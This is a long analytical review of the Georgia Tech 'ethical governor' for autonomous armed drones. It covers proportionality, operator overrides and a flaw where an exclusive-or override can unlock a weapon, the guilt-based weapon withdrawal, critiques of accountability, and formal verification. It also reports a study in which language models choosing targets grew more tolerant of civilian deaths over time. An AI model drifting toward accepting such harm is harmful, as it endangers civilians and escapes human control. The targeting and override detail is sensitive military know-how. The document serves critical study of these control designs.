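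Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, named robots' inability to ensure a proportionate response as one of his two most serious ethical concerns about them. An article in the newsletter of the British group Scientists for Global Responsibility argued that no computational reasoning would let a robot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, that nobody has a metric for disproportionate suffering, and that the task therefore needs human judgement. It conceded that humans make mistakes too, but said others can hold them to account. Sharkey later called for a ban on lethal targeting by free-ranging autonomous robots in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*.

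Nallur thought the difficulty starts before programming, because proportionality is hard for anyone to assess and therefore hard to derive a constraint from.

Sharkey separated an "easy" proportionality problem, choosing and aiming a weapon to limit collateral damage, from a "hard" one, deciding whether the attack is worth the loss of civilian lives at all. The estimator's search is an attempt at the easy problem, and an engineer can repair its faults. The robot never works on the hard problem, which people answer when they assign a priority from 1 to 5 and fill in the table, before anyone has seen the street where the robot will apply their answer.

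So the objection is right about the prototype, but it leaves open whether a judgement made in advance can be good enough. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that it can, because the law requires only that the use of a weapon be lawful given what is known when it is deployed. On this view, a commander may authorise an autonomous weapon after judging whether its possible attacks would be proportionate. The post adds that armies have already used such weapons proportionately. As an example of a more cautious option, it cites the SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot that monitors the demilitarised zone between the Koreas. The robot can reportedly operate without a human, but its operators use a mode that requires it to consult them before using force.

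Advance judgement is convincing when the commander can put an upper limit on the possible harm. A ship's captain who switches on a missile defence system in open sea knows that almost no civilians can be within range for the next few minutes. A commander who sends a drone over a town for ten hours knows much less, because a market may open, a funeral procession may set out, or the front may move so that hitting a given truck no longer brings any advantage. A judgement made at the start therefore becomes less reliable as missions get longer and places get busier.

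Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't say that a human must perform it. However, the article is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a court cannot try a drone. Software may still do the arithmetic, provided that an identifiable person has adopted its limits and is accountable for them.

People have no metric for this weighing either, which is a more awkward reply for the critics. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military officers and academic experts how much civilian harm they would accept in hypothetical attacks, and found little agreement. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal had thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same weight to military advantage and civilian injury. This weakens the idea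 that human judgement reliably finds the right answer, but it doesn't show that a table does. Averaging the experts' answers would only hide their disagreement.

### Recent models

Newer work, including the legal model by Zurek, Kwik and van Engers described earlier, still needs a person to supply the valuation.

Language models can read a description of a battle and answer in words, so a designer might consider using one in place of the missing formula. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets. All three models selected some civilian objects. The average number of civilian deaths they were willing to accept in a strike rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 in the later turns. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the figures are weak evidence about current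 systems. The rise still matters to designers because the models became more tolerant of civilian deaths without anyone deciding that they should, which can't happen with a fixed table.

A better use for such a model would be to find reasons against an attack, like an intelligence report that a school has moved into a warehouse. If the model can only raise the estimate of harm, its mistakes can block lawful attacks, but they lead to deaths only when a blocked attack would have saved lives.

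On the present evidence, a cautious designer would let the robot act alone only in the first column of the table, where the predicted civilian harm is zero, and would define that column by a strict limit on the probability of any civilian casualty. In every other case, the software can still search all the weapons and positions, discard any plan that another plan beats on both harm and success, and show a commander the few that remain. For the convoy above, assuming the trucks do not scatter, the commander would see two options: the four missiles alone, and the missiles followed by the bomb. The list would not include the immediate bomb strike, which the 2009 search would have chosen.

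## Authorising, overriding and tightening the constraints

The commander who chooses from that short list of plans shares power over the robot with the people who write its rules, accept them before launch or intervene while it is flying. In the Georgia Tech design, one person can usually make the robot more restrained, but making it less restrained usually takes two people. The design applies this principle inconsistently, and its override formula can reverse it.

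| Change | When | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the stored law of war | Before launch | Two people together |
| Write the rules for one mission | Before launch | One person writes them and another translates them for the machine; the operator then accepts each obligation |
| Stop a shot that the governor permits | In flight | The operator alone, at once |
| Force a shot that the governor blocks | In flight | Two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior |
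| Withdraw weapons after unexpected harm | In flight | The robot's software |
| Give the weapons back | In flight or after the mission | An operator who overrides the software, or reviewers after the mission |

### The responsibility advisor

An operator accepts the rules through a program called the responsibility advisor. Arkin and colleagues built part of it in 2009 inside MissionLab, their laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. The advisor works in five steps.

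1. The operator enters his name, military ID number and the date of his latest training. The advisor checks them against a server that stands in for the US military's information network.
2. He picks a mission from a library that a superior has already approved. He can read each mission's summary and history, and rehearse it in simulation.
3. The advisor displays the mission's obligations in plain text, one at a time, and he clicks a box to confirm that he is familiar with each. After each one he sees related cases from the news, with the applicable law and a relevance rating.
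4. The advisor displays any prohibitions that are new or have changed since his training, and he accepts these in the same way.
5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

The full design requires more, including ethicists' opinions on similar past missions. It also excludes civilian operators, on the grounds that only military personnel have the legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

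To test the prototype, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and logged on for two missions, one based on the Taliban funeral and the other on the *Apache Rules the Night* video. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. For the funeral, it displayed an obligation to fire on the fighters and a prohibition on firing near cultural property. Adding that the prohibition overrides the obligation would help, because the operator would then know before launch that the drone will not fire on the fighters. The test showed that the screens work, but the team was still running experiments on whether they make users follow the law more closely.

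The fourth step shows prohibitions that someone has changed or added, but not those that someone has deleted. An operator could therefore accept every screen and launch a robot without its hospital rule. The advisor should compare the full list of rules with the list from the operator's training and report anything missing.

The operator also accepts each rule as a written sentence, but the governor applies it as a formula, and the two can differ, as they do in the landmark rule. A few worked examples beside each rule, such as a truck 250 feet from a museum, would show the operator how the governor applies it more clearly than the legal text does.

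People who click through many boxes tend to stop reading them. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that their staff inspect. An advisor could occasionally include an obviously unlawful obligation, such as an order to attack ambulances, and send the operator back to the start if he accepts it.

### Who holds the two keys

The 2009 design requires "two-key permission" for changes to the stored law, but the team spelled out a two-key rule only for overrides. They adapted it from a US government and industry safety guide for unmanned systems. For an override, the robot must receive two valid messages in the right order from two different authorised people, and neither message may come from the robot.

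Requiring two keys protects against one careless or malicious person but does little against a mistake that both people share. In the Apache video, the pilot and the person heard ordering him to shoot the wounded man could have supplied both keys. The Crazyhorse crew could have turned one key while the people relaying the lawyer's advice turned the other. The second key gives more protection when held by someone outside the unit that wants to fire, such as a legal officer at another headquarters.

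The design also requires two keys based on where a rule is stored, but the direction of the change matters more. Correcting a typo in the stored law takes two people, while adding a mission obligation to attack every vehicle in a valley does not, although it permits far more shots. A better policy would require two approvals for any change that could turn a refusal into a permission, and one for any change that could only turn permissions into refusals. Software can tell the two kinds of change apart by running the old and new rules on every combination of true and false inputs.

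### The override and its flaw

During a mission, the 2007 design lets people reverse the governor's verdict through a function called exclusive-or, written ⊕, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If G is the governor's verdict and O is the override signal, permission to fire is

PTF = G ⊕ O

| Governor (G) | Override (O) | Permission to fire | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
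| False | False | False | The governor blocks the shot |
| False | True | True | People force a blocked shot |
| True | False | True | The governor permits the shot |
| True | True | False | The operator stops a permitted shot |

An operator can stop a permitted shot at once from his console, but forcing a blocked one takes several steps. He must read an explanation of every rule the shot would violate, including the text of the law if he asks for it, and tick off each rule. A second person must also authorise the override. The system then reports it to higher authority, to military lawyers and to unnamed "International Authorities". If the violation persists when the weapon is ready, the operator sees another warning and must pull the trigger a second time. From then on, Arkin and colleagues regard the robot as an extension of the soldier, and the people who forced the shot bear full responsibility.

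Each row of the table is correct by itself. The trouble starts when the governor's verdict changes while the override signal stays on.

| Time | Event | G | O | G ⊕ O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | An enemy convoy drives along an empty road | True | False | Weapon enabled |
| 14:01 | The operator has doubts about the trucks and presses stop | True | True | Weapon locked |
| 14:04 | The convoy parks beside a hospital | False | True | Weapon enabled |

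At 14:04 the operator does not want the robot to fire, and the governor forbids it, but the two refusals cancel out and the weapon is enabled. The prototype's controller always proposed an attack, so a robot using it would probably fire.

Pressing stop early is just as dangerous. G is false for most of a flight, because no obligation holds when there is nothing to attack. An operator who presses stop as a precaution before the drone crosses a friendly base therefore unlocks the weapon. If the controller then proposes an attack on a friendly truck, the governor's refusal has no effect. The fault also defeats the two-person rule, because one operator's stop authorises firing without a second person's approval.

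Making the signal last only a moment does not fix this. Suppose the radio link has a one-second delay. The operator sees that the governor has permitted a shot and presses stop, but before the signal arrives, an ambulance drives up and the governor changes its verdict to a refusal. The signal then reverses the refusal and permits the shot.

The cause is that one signal, which really means "reverse the verdict", has to serve for two opposite commands. The repair is to separate them. If S is the stop signal and K is the two-person command to force a shot, then

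PTF = (G OR K) AND NOT S

The weapon stays locked whenever S is true, regardless of G and K. At 14:04 the formula gives (False OR False) AND NOT True, which is false. A stop should remain in force until a person cancels it, even if the radio link fails. A force command should cover one target and expire after a short time, because a command that stayed active would unlock the weapon for whatever the robot encounters next.

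K is still too broad, because it overrides every rule at once. The operator has checked off violations of particular rules, so the command should lift only those rules. If two people lift the museum rule for a strike and an ambulance then arrives, the rule protecting medical vehicles should still block the shot. An engineer can arrange this by having the governor rerun every check except the lifted rule, including the search for the least harmful attack.

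### Whether anyone should be able to force a shot

Arkin and colleagues did not generally recommend using the force command and thought it might "be wise to omit it entirely", so that the system could err only on the side of holding fire.

They drew their reason for keeping the option open from Michael Walzer, who described several attitudes to the laws of war. Some people set the laws aside when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms, and others let them erode because their cause feels urgent. A third attitude is to respect the laws whatever the consequences, and a fourth is to break them only when facing "imminent catastrophe". The team wanted robots to take the third, while possibly leaving the fourth to human beings.

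Walzer's main example of such a catastrophe was the prospect of a Nazi victory over Britain in 1940. It is for a government to decide whether its country's survival depends on breaking the law. An operator and his immediate superior, to whom the team would ideally give the keys, will hardly ever face that decision over a single drone strike.

A more common reason to want the command is that the governor's data is wrong. It may block a strike on a building that stopped being a hospital last year. In that case people should correct the map, with evidence and two approvals, and let the governor check the attack again. This also fixes the error for later missions and leaves the other rules in force. A crew that wants to fire may be too quick to believe that the hospital has closed, so one of the approvals should come from someone who keeps the list of medical sites.

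Without a force command, a commander can still attack with a weapon under human control and be held responsible for it in the usual way. Leaving the command out is a serious loss only when the robot is the only weapon close enough to protect soldiers or civilians in danger. In those cases there is also the least time to read a list of violations and find a second key-holder. A first design is therefore safer without the command.

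### Tightening the limits after harm

The governor can permit a strike that causes deaths it did not predict. A second component, the ethical adaptor, then takes weapons away from the robot. It keeps a running score that the team called "guilt", though they made clear that the robot feels nothing.

After each strike the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. It compares the result with the estimate it made before firing. For each type of damage i, the adaptor adds guilt when

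d<sub>i</sub> − d̂<sub>i</sub> > t<sub>i</sub>

where d is the observed damage, d̂ the predicted damage and t a tolerance. If t is zero for civilian casualties, a single unexpected casualty is enough. Arkin and colleagues adapted the formula for the amount from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which gives the probability that a person will feel guilty:

guilt added = a × (β − θ)

Here β is a weighted sum of the harm plus an amount for criticism from operators, θ is a threshold that people set for the robot before the mission, and a is a scaling factor that falls as the mission becomes more important. Each weapon class has its own limit, lowest for the most destructive class. When the total passes a class's limit, the adaptor switches that class off for the rest of the mission. If the total reaches an overall maximum, the adaptor switches off every weapon, but the robot can still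 do reconnaissance. The total can only rise during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

In the published run, an unmanned helicopter armed with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrolled between two kill zones. The maximum was 100, and a was 0.75 for a mission of medium importance. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians or buildings. Ground forces then found two dead noncombatants, and the helicopter's sensors showed that the blast had badly damaged a civilian building.

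| Component | Weight | Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Excess noncombatant casualties | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Excess damage to buildings | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The products add up to 77, and 0.75 × 77 = 57.75. That was above the limit for bombs, so the adaptor withdrew them. In the second kill zone the robot had to use a Hellfire and again harmed more noncombatants than it had predicted. The total reached the maximum, so the adaptor switched off all the weapons.

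The run shows that the mechanism works as the team intended, but it does not show which settings are good, because the team chose every number arbitrarily. It also raises several problems for anyone who copies the design.

The first is the infinite weight. In standard computer arithmetic, zero times infinity gives "not a number", and testing whether that value exceeds a limit always returns false. A programmer who copied the formula as printed could therefore build an adaptor that never withdraws a weapon. A direct rule that any friendly casualty switches off all weapons avoids this problem.

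The run also departs from the definition of "excess". By definition, the last two components count harm beyond what the target's importance allows, but in the run they measure how far the harm exceeded the prediction, with two deaths counted as one step. The governor's table allows low harm at medium priority, so under the stated definition the last two scores would be zero and the strike would add only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points. Comparing harm with the prediction is better, because a wrong prediction suggests a fault in the software that will also assess the next strike.

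The scaling factor makes little sense for the same reason. The first strike would have added 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance, so on the important mission the robot would lose its last weapon after the third such mistake instead of the second. But a mission's importance doesn't make a faulty estimate any less faulty, and the governor already tolerates more harm when the target is important.

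The adaptor also depends on someone finding and reporting the dead. Without the report from ground forces, the robot would have recorded only the damaged building, and its guilt would have risen by 0.75 × 25 = 18.75. A drone operating alone over enemy territory would therefore keep its weapons longer than one with ground forces reporting back.

Finally, switching to a smaller weapon helps only if the size of the blast caused the unpredicted deaths. If the robot mistook a family for fighters, replacing a bomb with a Hellfire missile does not correct the mistake. A stricter rule would disable every weapon after the first unpredicted death until a person had found the cause. In the simulated run, that would have prevented the second group of casualties. But soldiers who rely on the robot could lose its protection in the middle of a fight, which is another reason to give them a second means of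 defence.

The team planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions to the rules, but had not built it by 2012. Arkin and colleagues said that operators who override the adaptor must accept responsibility and submit to an outside review, but they did not say that the override requires two people. Because the override returns weapons to a robot that has just caused unexpected deaths, it should need at least the same approvals as forcing a shot.

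### Matthias's criticism

All these controls belong to the army whose weapons they restrain. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) argued that the resulting conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed, and he called the governor metaphor "dangerously misleading". The people who run a steam engine want its speed to stay within limits, so they have no reason to cheat its governor. The people who design and operate a war robot also want to win, and the rules sometimes make that harder.

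He expanded on this in an interview, published in German as *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (Reisener and Lehr, 2012). He said an impartial rule will sometimes favour the enemy, so a military has an interest in building in an interpretation that favours its own side. Officials write the rules of engagement in secret, and neither the public nor the enemy can read the code that applies them. He wanted independent outsiders to design such modules, under democratic control and with open code. Even then he doubted that the robots could be acceptable and favoured an international ban.

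This is his strongest criticism, and the parts of the design described earlier support it. The army sets the certainty thresholds, the target priorities and the table of tolerated harm, and it can switch off any rule. The two-key rule does not help, because both keys belong to the same army. But "impossible" goes too far. Armies do sometimes accept limits that put them at a disadvantage, as when US commanders declined to strike the Taliban funeral. Since the treaties are public, a state could also publish the formulas that encode them and keep its mission rules secret. It would have reason to show the exact distances only to independent inspectors, because an enemy might use them to work out how close to a museum it can safely park.

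Matthias also objected that the governor treats morality as the correction of deviations from a reference action, which leaves out conscience and dissent. This misdescribes the mechanism, since the governor tests a shot in advance and does not correct it afterwards, but the point about dissent holds. In the interview he recalled people who refused orders under the Nazis and soldiers who would not shoot at crowds during the Arab Spring. Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers who break good rules leaves out those who refuse to follow bad ones. A governor can block an order that breaks its stored rules, but it cannot reject the rules themselves as immoral. If a dictator deletes the ban on firing at civilians, every robot in the fleet will follow the changed rules.

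Matthias's third objection was that the concept confuses law, rules of engagement and morality. His example was two rules for the Kosovo conflict that Arkin had quoted. One protected civilians and civilian objects, and the other made enemy aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target. Matthias read the second as covering civilian airliners, which contradicts the first. This contradiction would matter little in the governor, because a prohibition that applies overrides any obligation, so the airliner would be safe if the software recognised it as civilian. His broader complaint is fair, though, because the word "ethical" suggests more than a check against law and orders can provide.

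### Who answers when the constraints were wrong

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that waging war justly requires someone to be responsible for each unlawful killing, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon did. Matthias had described a similar "responsibility gap" for machines that learn in a 2004 paper, because an operator who cannot predict a machine does not really control it.

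Arkin and colleagues replied that explicit acceptance of responsibility can solve the problem. The officer, translator and operator behind each obligation are responsible for it, and a developer who adds any constraint is responsible for that constraint. Because people can inspect the robot's rules, responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it. They also cited Matthias's own statement that with symbolic rules "we can always check the stored information". Their design allows the robot to learn only through explicit changes to its rules, which are made between missions and shown to the operator before the next one. They admitted that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

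The reply works well for some mistakes and badly for others.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The commander's order was unlawful | The officer who wrote it, and the operator if the fault was plain from the text |
| The formula left out part of the rule | The translator, and whoever tested the formula |
| The stored reading of the law was wrong | The lawyer and the second person who approved it |
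| Two people forced an unlawful shot | Both of them |
| The camera software mistook a farmer for a fighter | Perhaps nobody in particular |

Matthias's responsibility gap remains in the last row. The constraints are symbolic, but current recognition software learns from examples, and no one can inspect it to find out why it labelled a farmer as a fighter. The operator does not change that by typing his name. He can fairly accept responsibility only if he knows what he is accepting, so the advisor should also display how often the software has made such errors in testing, and under what conditions.

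A signature also does not settle legal guilt. Most war crimes require intent and knowledge, and an engineer who carelessly drops an exception from a formula has neither. But under the first Additional Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. The victims may therefore have a claim against the state even when no individual is guilty of a crime, although this falls short of what Sparrow demanded.

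The public may also blame the robot itself, which would leave nobody to punish or retrain. In the survey that Arkin reported to the Army, respondents held the soldier most responsible for lethal errors, both his own and those of a robot under his direct control. Forty per cent also held an autonomous robot responsible for its errors to a significant or very significant extent. Respondents with military experience assigned the least blame to anyone.

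To trace a bad rule past the operator to its author, an investigator needs a record of who wrote it. The Georgia Tech constraint record has no field for names. A designer should add fields for the author, the translator, the approvers and the date of each approval, and keep every old version.

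## What the two published simulations did

Most of the faults described so far come from a close reading of the design, but Arkin's team also ran the governor. The 2009 report describes two simulated flights step by step. In each, an armed drone found one group of enemy forces and its controller proposed an attack. The governor blocked the attack on a funeral and allowed the one on a convoy.

### The set-up

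The team simulated the flights in MissionLab. According to Arkin's project page, this software can carry out a plan with real or simulated robots, so the same missions could in principle have run on hardware. Arkin and colleagues noted in 2012 that other researchers can get the software for free. Those researchers could rebuild the two scenes only roughly, however, because the report gives no distances between the objects in them.

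The drone was a fixed-wing aircraft on a "hunter-killer" mission, meaning it looked for targets and attacked them itself. It flew a planned route over an area with two kill zones, one containing a cemetery and the other a hospital and an apartment building. It could attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside the zones. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The targets had priority 2, a level at which the governor allows only low civilian harm.

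The controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified. The team expected the controller of a robot in real use to have limits too, so the flights don't show how often a governor would have to intervene with such a controller.

The simulator also supplied the labels. In *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book for the website Just Security, Park writes that Arkin's argument starts from a hypothetical situation in which all the other necessary technologies exist. Park says the book closes with "a simple test-program".

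### The funeral

In the first zone, the drone detected enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the cemetery, and its controller proposed to attack them. The governor's evidence generator then posted a set of statements about the scene. The report gives four of them:

- The target is within the kill zone.
- The target is identified.
- The target is near a cultural landmark.
- The target is a gathering of enemy soldiers.

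The landmark rule was true because the software counted the cemetery as a landmark. The interpreter therefore sent a suppression message to the lethality permitter, and the planning system received the name of the rule to pass on to the human commander. The published account ends there, although the controller would presumably have proposed the same attack again along the rest of the drone's route.

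In this run, the parts of the governor worked together to apply this rule. If the interpreter had failed to match the statement about the landmark to the name in the rule, the prohibition would have been false. The drone had orders to attack gatherings of soldiers, so an obligation would probably have been true, and the governor would then have blocked an attack on the mourners only if it found no acceptable weapon.

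None of the four statements mentions a funeral or civilian mourners. The governor protected the mourners because they were in a cemetery. If the same men had buried their dead in an open field, the landmark rule would not have applied, and the drone could have attacked unless the harm search had counted some of the mourners as civilians.

Arkin based the scene on a July 2006 gathering of fighters in Afghanistan that US commanders had decided not to strike. Lolita Baldor of the Associated Press reported the decision that September, after NBC News had published a photograph of the fighters standing in rows. NBC put their number at 190. According to the military's statement, observers watched the group for a considerable time before concluding that it was on cemetery grounds and probably holding a funeral. In the simulation, the site was already labeled as a cemetery at the start.

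The team also moved the scene for the 2009 simulation, putting the cemetery inside a designated kill zone. In Arkin's 2007 write-up, the group was outside the zone, so the rule against attacks outside the mission boundaries would have blocked the shot even if nobody had known about the cemetery. Moving the group made the landmark rule the deciding one, so the run tested that rule better but re-enacted the event less closely. It also meant that the boundary rule, one of the three prohibitions printed in the report, was never needed to block an attack in either flight.

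### The convoy

In the other kill zone, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The controller again proposed an attack. This time the governor found that the attack violated no prohibition and that the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applied. It then searched for a weapon and a place to release it.

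The report illustrates one position that the search rejected, from which a GBU-12 would have damaged the hospital. The search also ruled out positions from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, and eventually found one that spared both buildings. The taxi was still inside the area where civilians might die, but the target's priority allowed limited harm, so the governor permitted the drone to drop the bomb.

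The team explained that no release position could have removed the risk to civilians completely, which was true of the bomb. By the team's figures, a GBU-12 has to land within 1,000 feet of a convoy to destroy it and can kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. Any GBU-12 strike that destroys the convoy therefore endangers a taxi within 1,000 feet of the trucks. The corresponding distances for a Hellfire are 10 and 20 feet, so it could have reached the taxi only if the taxi stood within about 30 feet of a truck. The search stopped before reaching the Hellfire because the bomb's harm was tolerable.

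The same figures settled the fate of the two buildings before the drone took off. Let h be the distance from the convoy to the hospital, N the bomb's radius for enemy casualties and S its radius for structural damage. The robot can spare the hospital by aiming to one side of the trucks, as long as they stay within N. An aim point that does this exists whenever

h + N > S

With N at 1,000 feet and S at 500, this holds for every value of h, even zero. If the convoy had parked at the hospital's front door, the search would still have found somewhere to drop the bomb, although the patients would have been well within the bomb's reach. The scene had two protected buildings. If each counts as a single point, it would take at least seven to rule out every aim point, with one beside the trucks and six in a ring around them.

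A smaller value of N would have made the test harder. With N at 100 feet, for example, the hospital rule would have excluded the bomb whenever the convoy was within 400 feet of the building, and the search would have had to try a Hellfire. The convoy flight therefore shows that the software can reject a bad position and go on to a better one, but with the numbers used, a better one was certain to exist.

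The target's priority made less difference than the account suggests. Raising it from 2 to 5 would not have changed the result, because the search keeps the least harmful position for the bomb at any priority. Lowering it to 1 would have changed the weapon, because the table of tolerated harm allows no civilian harm at that level and the governor would have had to reject the bomb. A run at priority 1 would have shown whether the table controls the weapon. Anyone who repeats the flight should take the value of 2 from the set-up, because the word "moderate" in the convoy scene might lead an engineer to enter 3, which allows medium harm.

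### Which branches the flights reached

The governor's procedure, including the weapon search and the operator's override, can branch or end in at least eleven ways. The two simulated flights reached three of them.

| Situation | What the procedure should do | Published flight |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has no authority to use force, or nobody has accepted responsibility | Leave the weapon locked | None |
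| The identification is too uncertain | Hold fire and look again | None |
| The shot violates a prohibition | Hold fire, report and replan | Funeral |
| The target has surrendered or is wounded | Notify friendly forces | None |
| No obligation is true | Hold fire and continue the mission | None |
| A release position violates a prohibition | Try another position | Convoy |
| No position is acceptable for the chosen weapon | Try a less powerful weapon | None |
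| No weapon is acceptable | Hold fire | None |
| An acceptable weapon and position exist | Allow the attack | Convoy |
| The operator stops a permitted shot | Lock the weapon | None |
| Two people force a blocked shot | Unlock the weapon | None |

The gaps matter more for some rows than for others. The "no obligation" branch is Arkin's main safeguard beyond the law itself, and if it failed, the robot would attack lawful targets that nobody had asked it to attack. In 2012, Arkin and colleagues added an instruction to hold fire when no weapon is acceptable, but no published run tests it. The only governor flight they described in that paper was the funeral, which never reaches the weapon search.

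The simulations tested even the landmark rule only in part. The rule depends on whether the target is identified and whether it is near a landmark, which gives four combinations. The funeral simulation had an identified target near a landmark, and the convoy simulation had an identified target away from any landmark. Neither had an unidentified target, so the other two combinations went untested.

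After the simulated helicopter killed two civilians, the guilt mechanism disabled its bombs, so it switched to a Hellfire missile. This case adds little to this table because the governor's search did not cause the switch.

The team may have run more simulations than it published, but readers cannot judge the unpublished ones. The 2009 report describes the two flights as part of a series, and in 2012 Arkin and colleagues referred readers to the book for the other scenarios. Arkin told the Army that the test scenarios were complete, and he listed a video of an operator interface for the governor among the results. However, the book presents its override interface as a concept.

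Arkin's team claimed only that the flights tested whether the governor was feasible. Readers of the book worried that the work would be given more weight than that. On the page with Park's synopsis, the law professor Sarah Knuckey calls the book foundational but warns that lawyers may find it "overly optimistic" about programming the laws of war. Philip Alston, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, was harsher. He argued that, despite Arkin's caveats, years of Pentagon funding for the research had helped in "assuaging the consciences" of people who want few casualties on their own side and many on the other. Two successful demonstrations can serve that purpose however modestly Arkin's team describes them. But the coverage table is a better reason for caution than the source of the money, because the table would be the same whoever had paid for the research.

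### The four scenarios of 2007

Two years before the flights, Section 6 of the 2007 report had set out four scenarios for the ethical use of force:

- the Taliban funeral in Afghanistan
- *Apache Rules the Night*, the helicopter video from Iraq
- a guard robot in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea
- a robot facing a sniper in a city

The earlier scenarios were written examples, because the prototype did not yet exist. Only the funeral scenario became a published test of a firing decision. The convoy scenario, used in the other published simulation, was not among them.

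Arkin and colleagues tested the responsibility advisor with the Apache video, but in that test no simulated drone had to decide whether to shoot the wounded man.

The 2009 report and the 2012 overview contain no run of the Korean or the sniper scenario. Arkin's list of results for the Army includes four demonstration videos, which cover the operator interface, the advisor, the governor and the guilt mechanism. According to that list, the governor's tests used a fixed-wing aircraft, which would not suit a guard post or a street.

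The unpublished scenarios would have been harder because they depend on judging people's condition or actions. In the Apache case, the system would have to notice that a man is wounded. A guard robot would have to recognise a person trying to surrender, and a robot hunting a sniper would have to tell which of the people at the windows had fired. The funeral and the convoy involve mostly fixed places, such as a cemetery, a hospital and an apartment building, which a map can show. Even the taxi was stationary, and the report describes it as clearly identified.

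In 2009, no perception software could reliably recognize wounded or surrendering people, so the team could not have tested the whole task. They could still have tested the governor's part of it, but no published flight does. The simulator supplied the governor with the information that the target was near a landmark, and it could just as easily have supplied the information that the target was wounded. One more run of that kind would have shown whether the surrender branch holds fire, a step missing from the written procedure.

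## Designing tests that could show compliance

A few more simulated flights could test the branches that the published ones missed, but they would leave most of an army's or a court's questions unanswered. Showing that a robot complies with the law of war takes more than one kind of test, because the gate must apply the stored rules correctly, the rules must state the law correctly, and the information that reaches the gate must be accurate.

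| Test | What a pass can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every combination of facts | The gate never unlocks the weapon against its own rules | Whether the rules are lawful and the facts true |
| Scenes that lawyers write and testers enter as facts | The rules give the answers the lawyers expect | Scenes the lawyers did not think of, and perception |
| Simulated flight with labels supplied | The parts of the software work together | Perception |
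| Simulated or recorded sensor data | How often perception errs in the tested conditions | Other conditions, and new enemy tricks |
| Field trial with real robots and actors | The whole system works in real light, weather and radio traffic | Rare failures |

### Checking every combination

The rules work on a finite list of true-or-false facts, so a computer can test every combination. Sixteen facts give 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 combinations, which take well under a second to test. Forty facts give about 1.1 trillion, which would take almost 13 days at a million per second, though programs called SAT solvers can usually check the rules without listing every case.

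The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher have used model checking on ethical reasoners for more than a decade. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied it to the Bristol robot that leaves its task to keep a person out of danger, in this case a hole in the ground. For each action open to the robot, a component called the consequence engine predicts whether the person or the robot will fall into the hole, and whether either will collide with something. The team gave the engine four abstract actions with four possible outcomes each, which makes 16 facts, and the model checker explored every combination. One of the properties it proved was:

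always: if the engine chooses action a, and the person falls after a, then the person falls after every other action too

So the engine lets someone fall only when it predicts that nothing it could do would help.

A model checker can also follow sequences of events, which a table of combinations cannot show. An engineer could use one to try to prove that after an operator presses stop, the weapon stays locked until someone cancels the stop. The proof would fail for the override in Arkin's 2007 design, and the checker would print the sequence of events that unlocks the weapon.

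Arkin wrote in his 2017 chapter for UNODA that formal verification methods are "crucial" for ensuring ethical behaviour. Researchers who do this verification state its limits carefully. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports that Ethan, which chooses emergency plans for unmanned aircraft, provably picks the most ethical one "to the best of its beliefs". In workshop slides, Fisher wrote that such a proof covers "not what system does, but what it tries to do".

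The 2015 work on the Bristol robot gives a measure of that gap. To check a whole scene, the team had to replace the physical world with a five-by-five grid, where two simulated people each had an even chance of moving towards the hole at every step. An exact calculation showed that the robot in the grid always saved at least one person and saved both about 28% of the time. The rates were much lower in the earlier physical experiment, with small robots playing the people, where the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot could reach any square in a single step. The physical robot also ran a different implementation of the engine.

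### Whether the rules are the right ones

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) described a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire in the dark. Its software applied the principle of double effect, which is also the basis of the Georgia Tech search for the least harmful attack. The designers assigned +10 to people's safety and −1 to having the lights on, to represent the electricity used. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the software treated the −1 as a bad effect used as the means to a good one. The principle forbids this, so the software ruled out the evacuation.

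The program had followed its rules correctly, but its designers had not foreseen the result. Dennis and Fisher thought many of the people asked to approve such a system would not have foreseen it either.

Their remedy is to describe a scene, state what ought to happen in it, and check that it does happen however the other conditions vary. For an unmanned aircraft that has to make an emergency landing, they listed four possible sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker went through the combinations of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would use the road only if no empty field was available.

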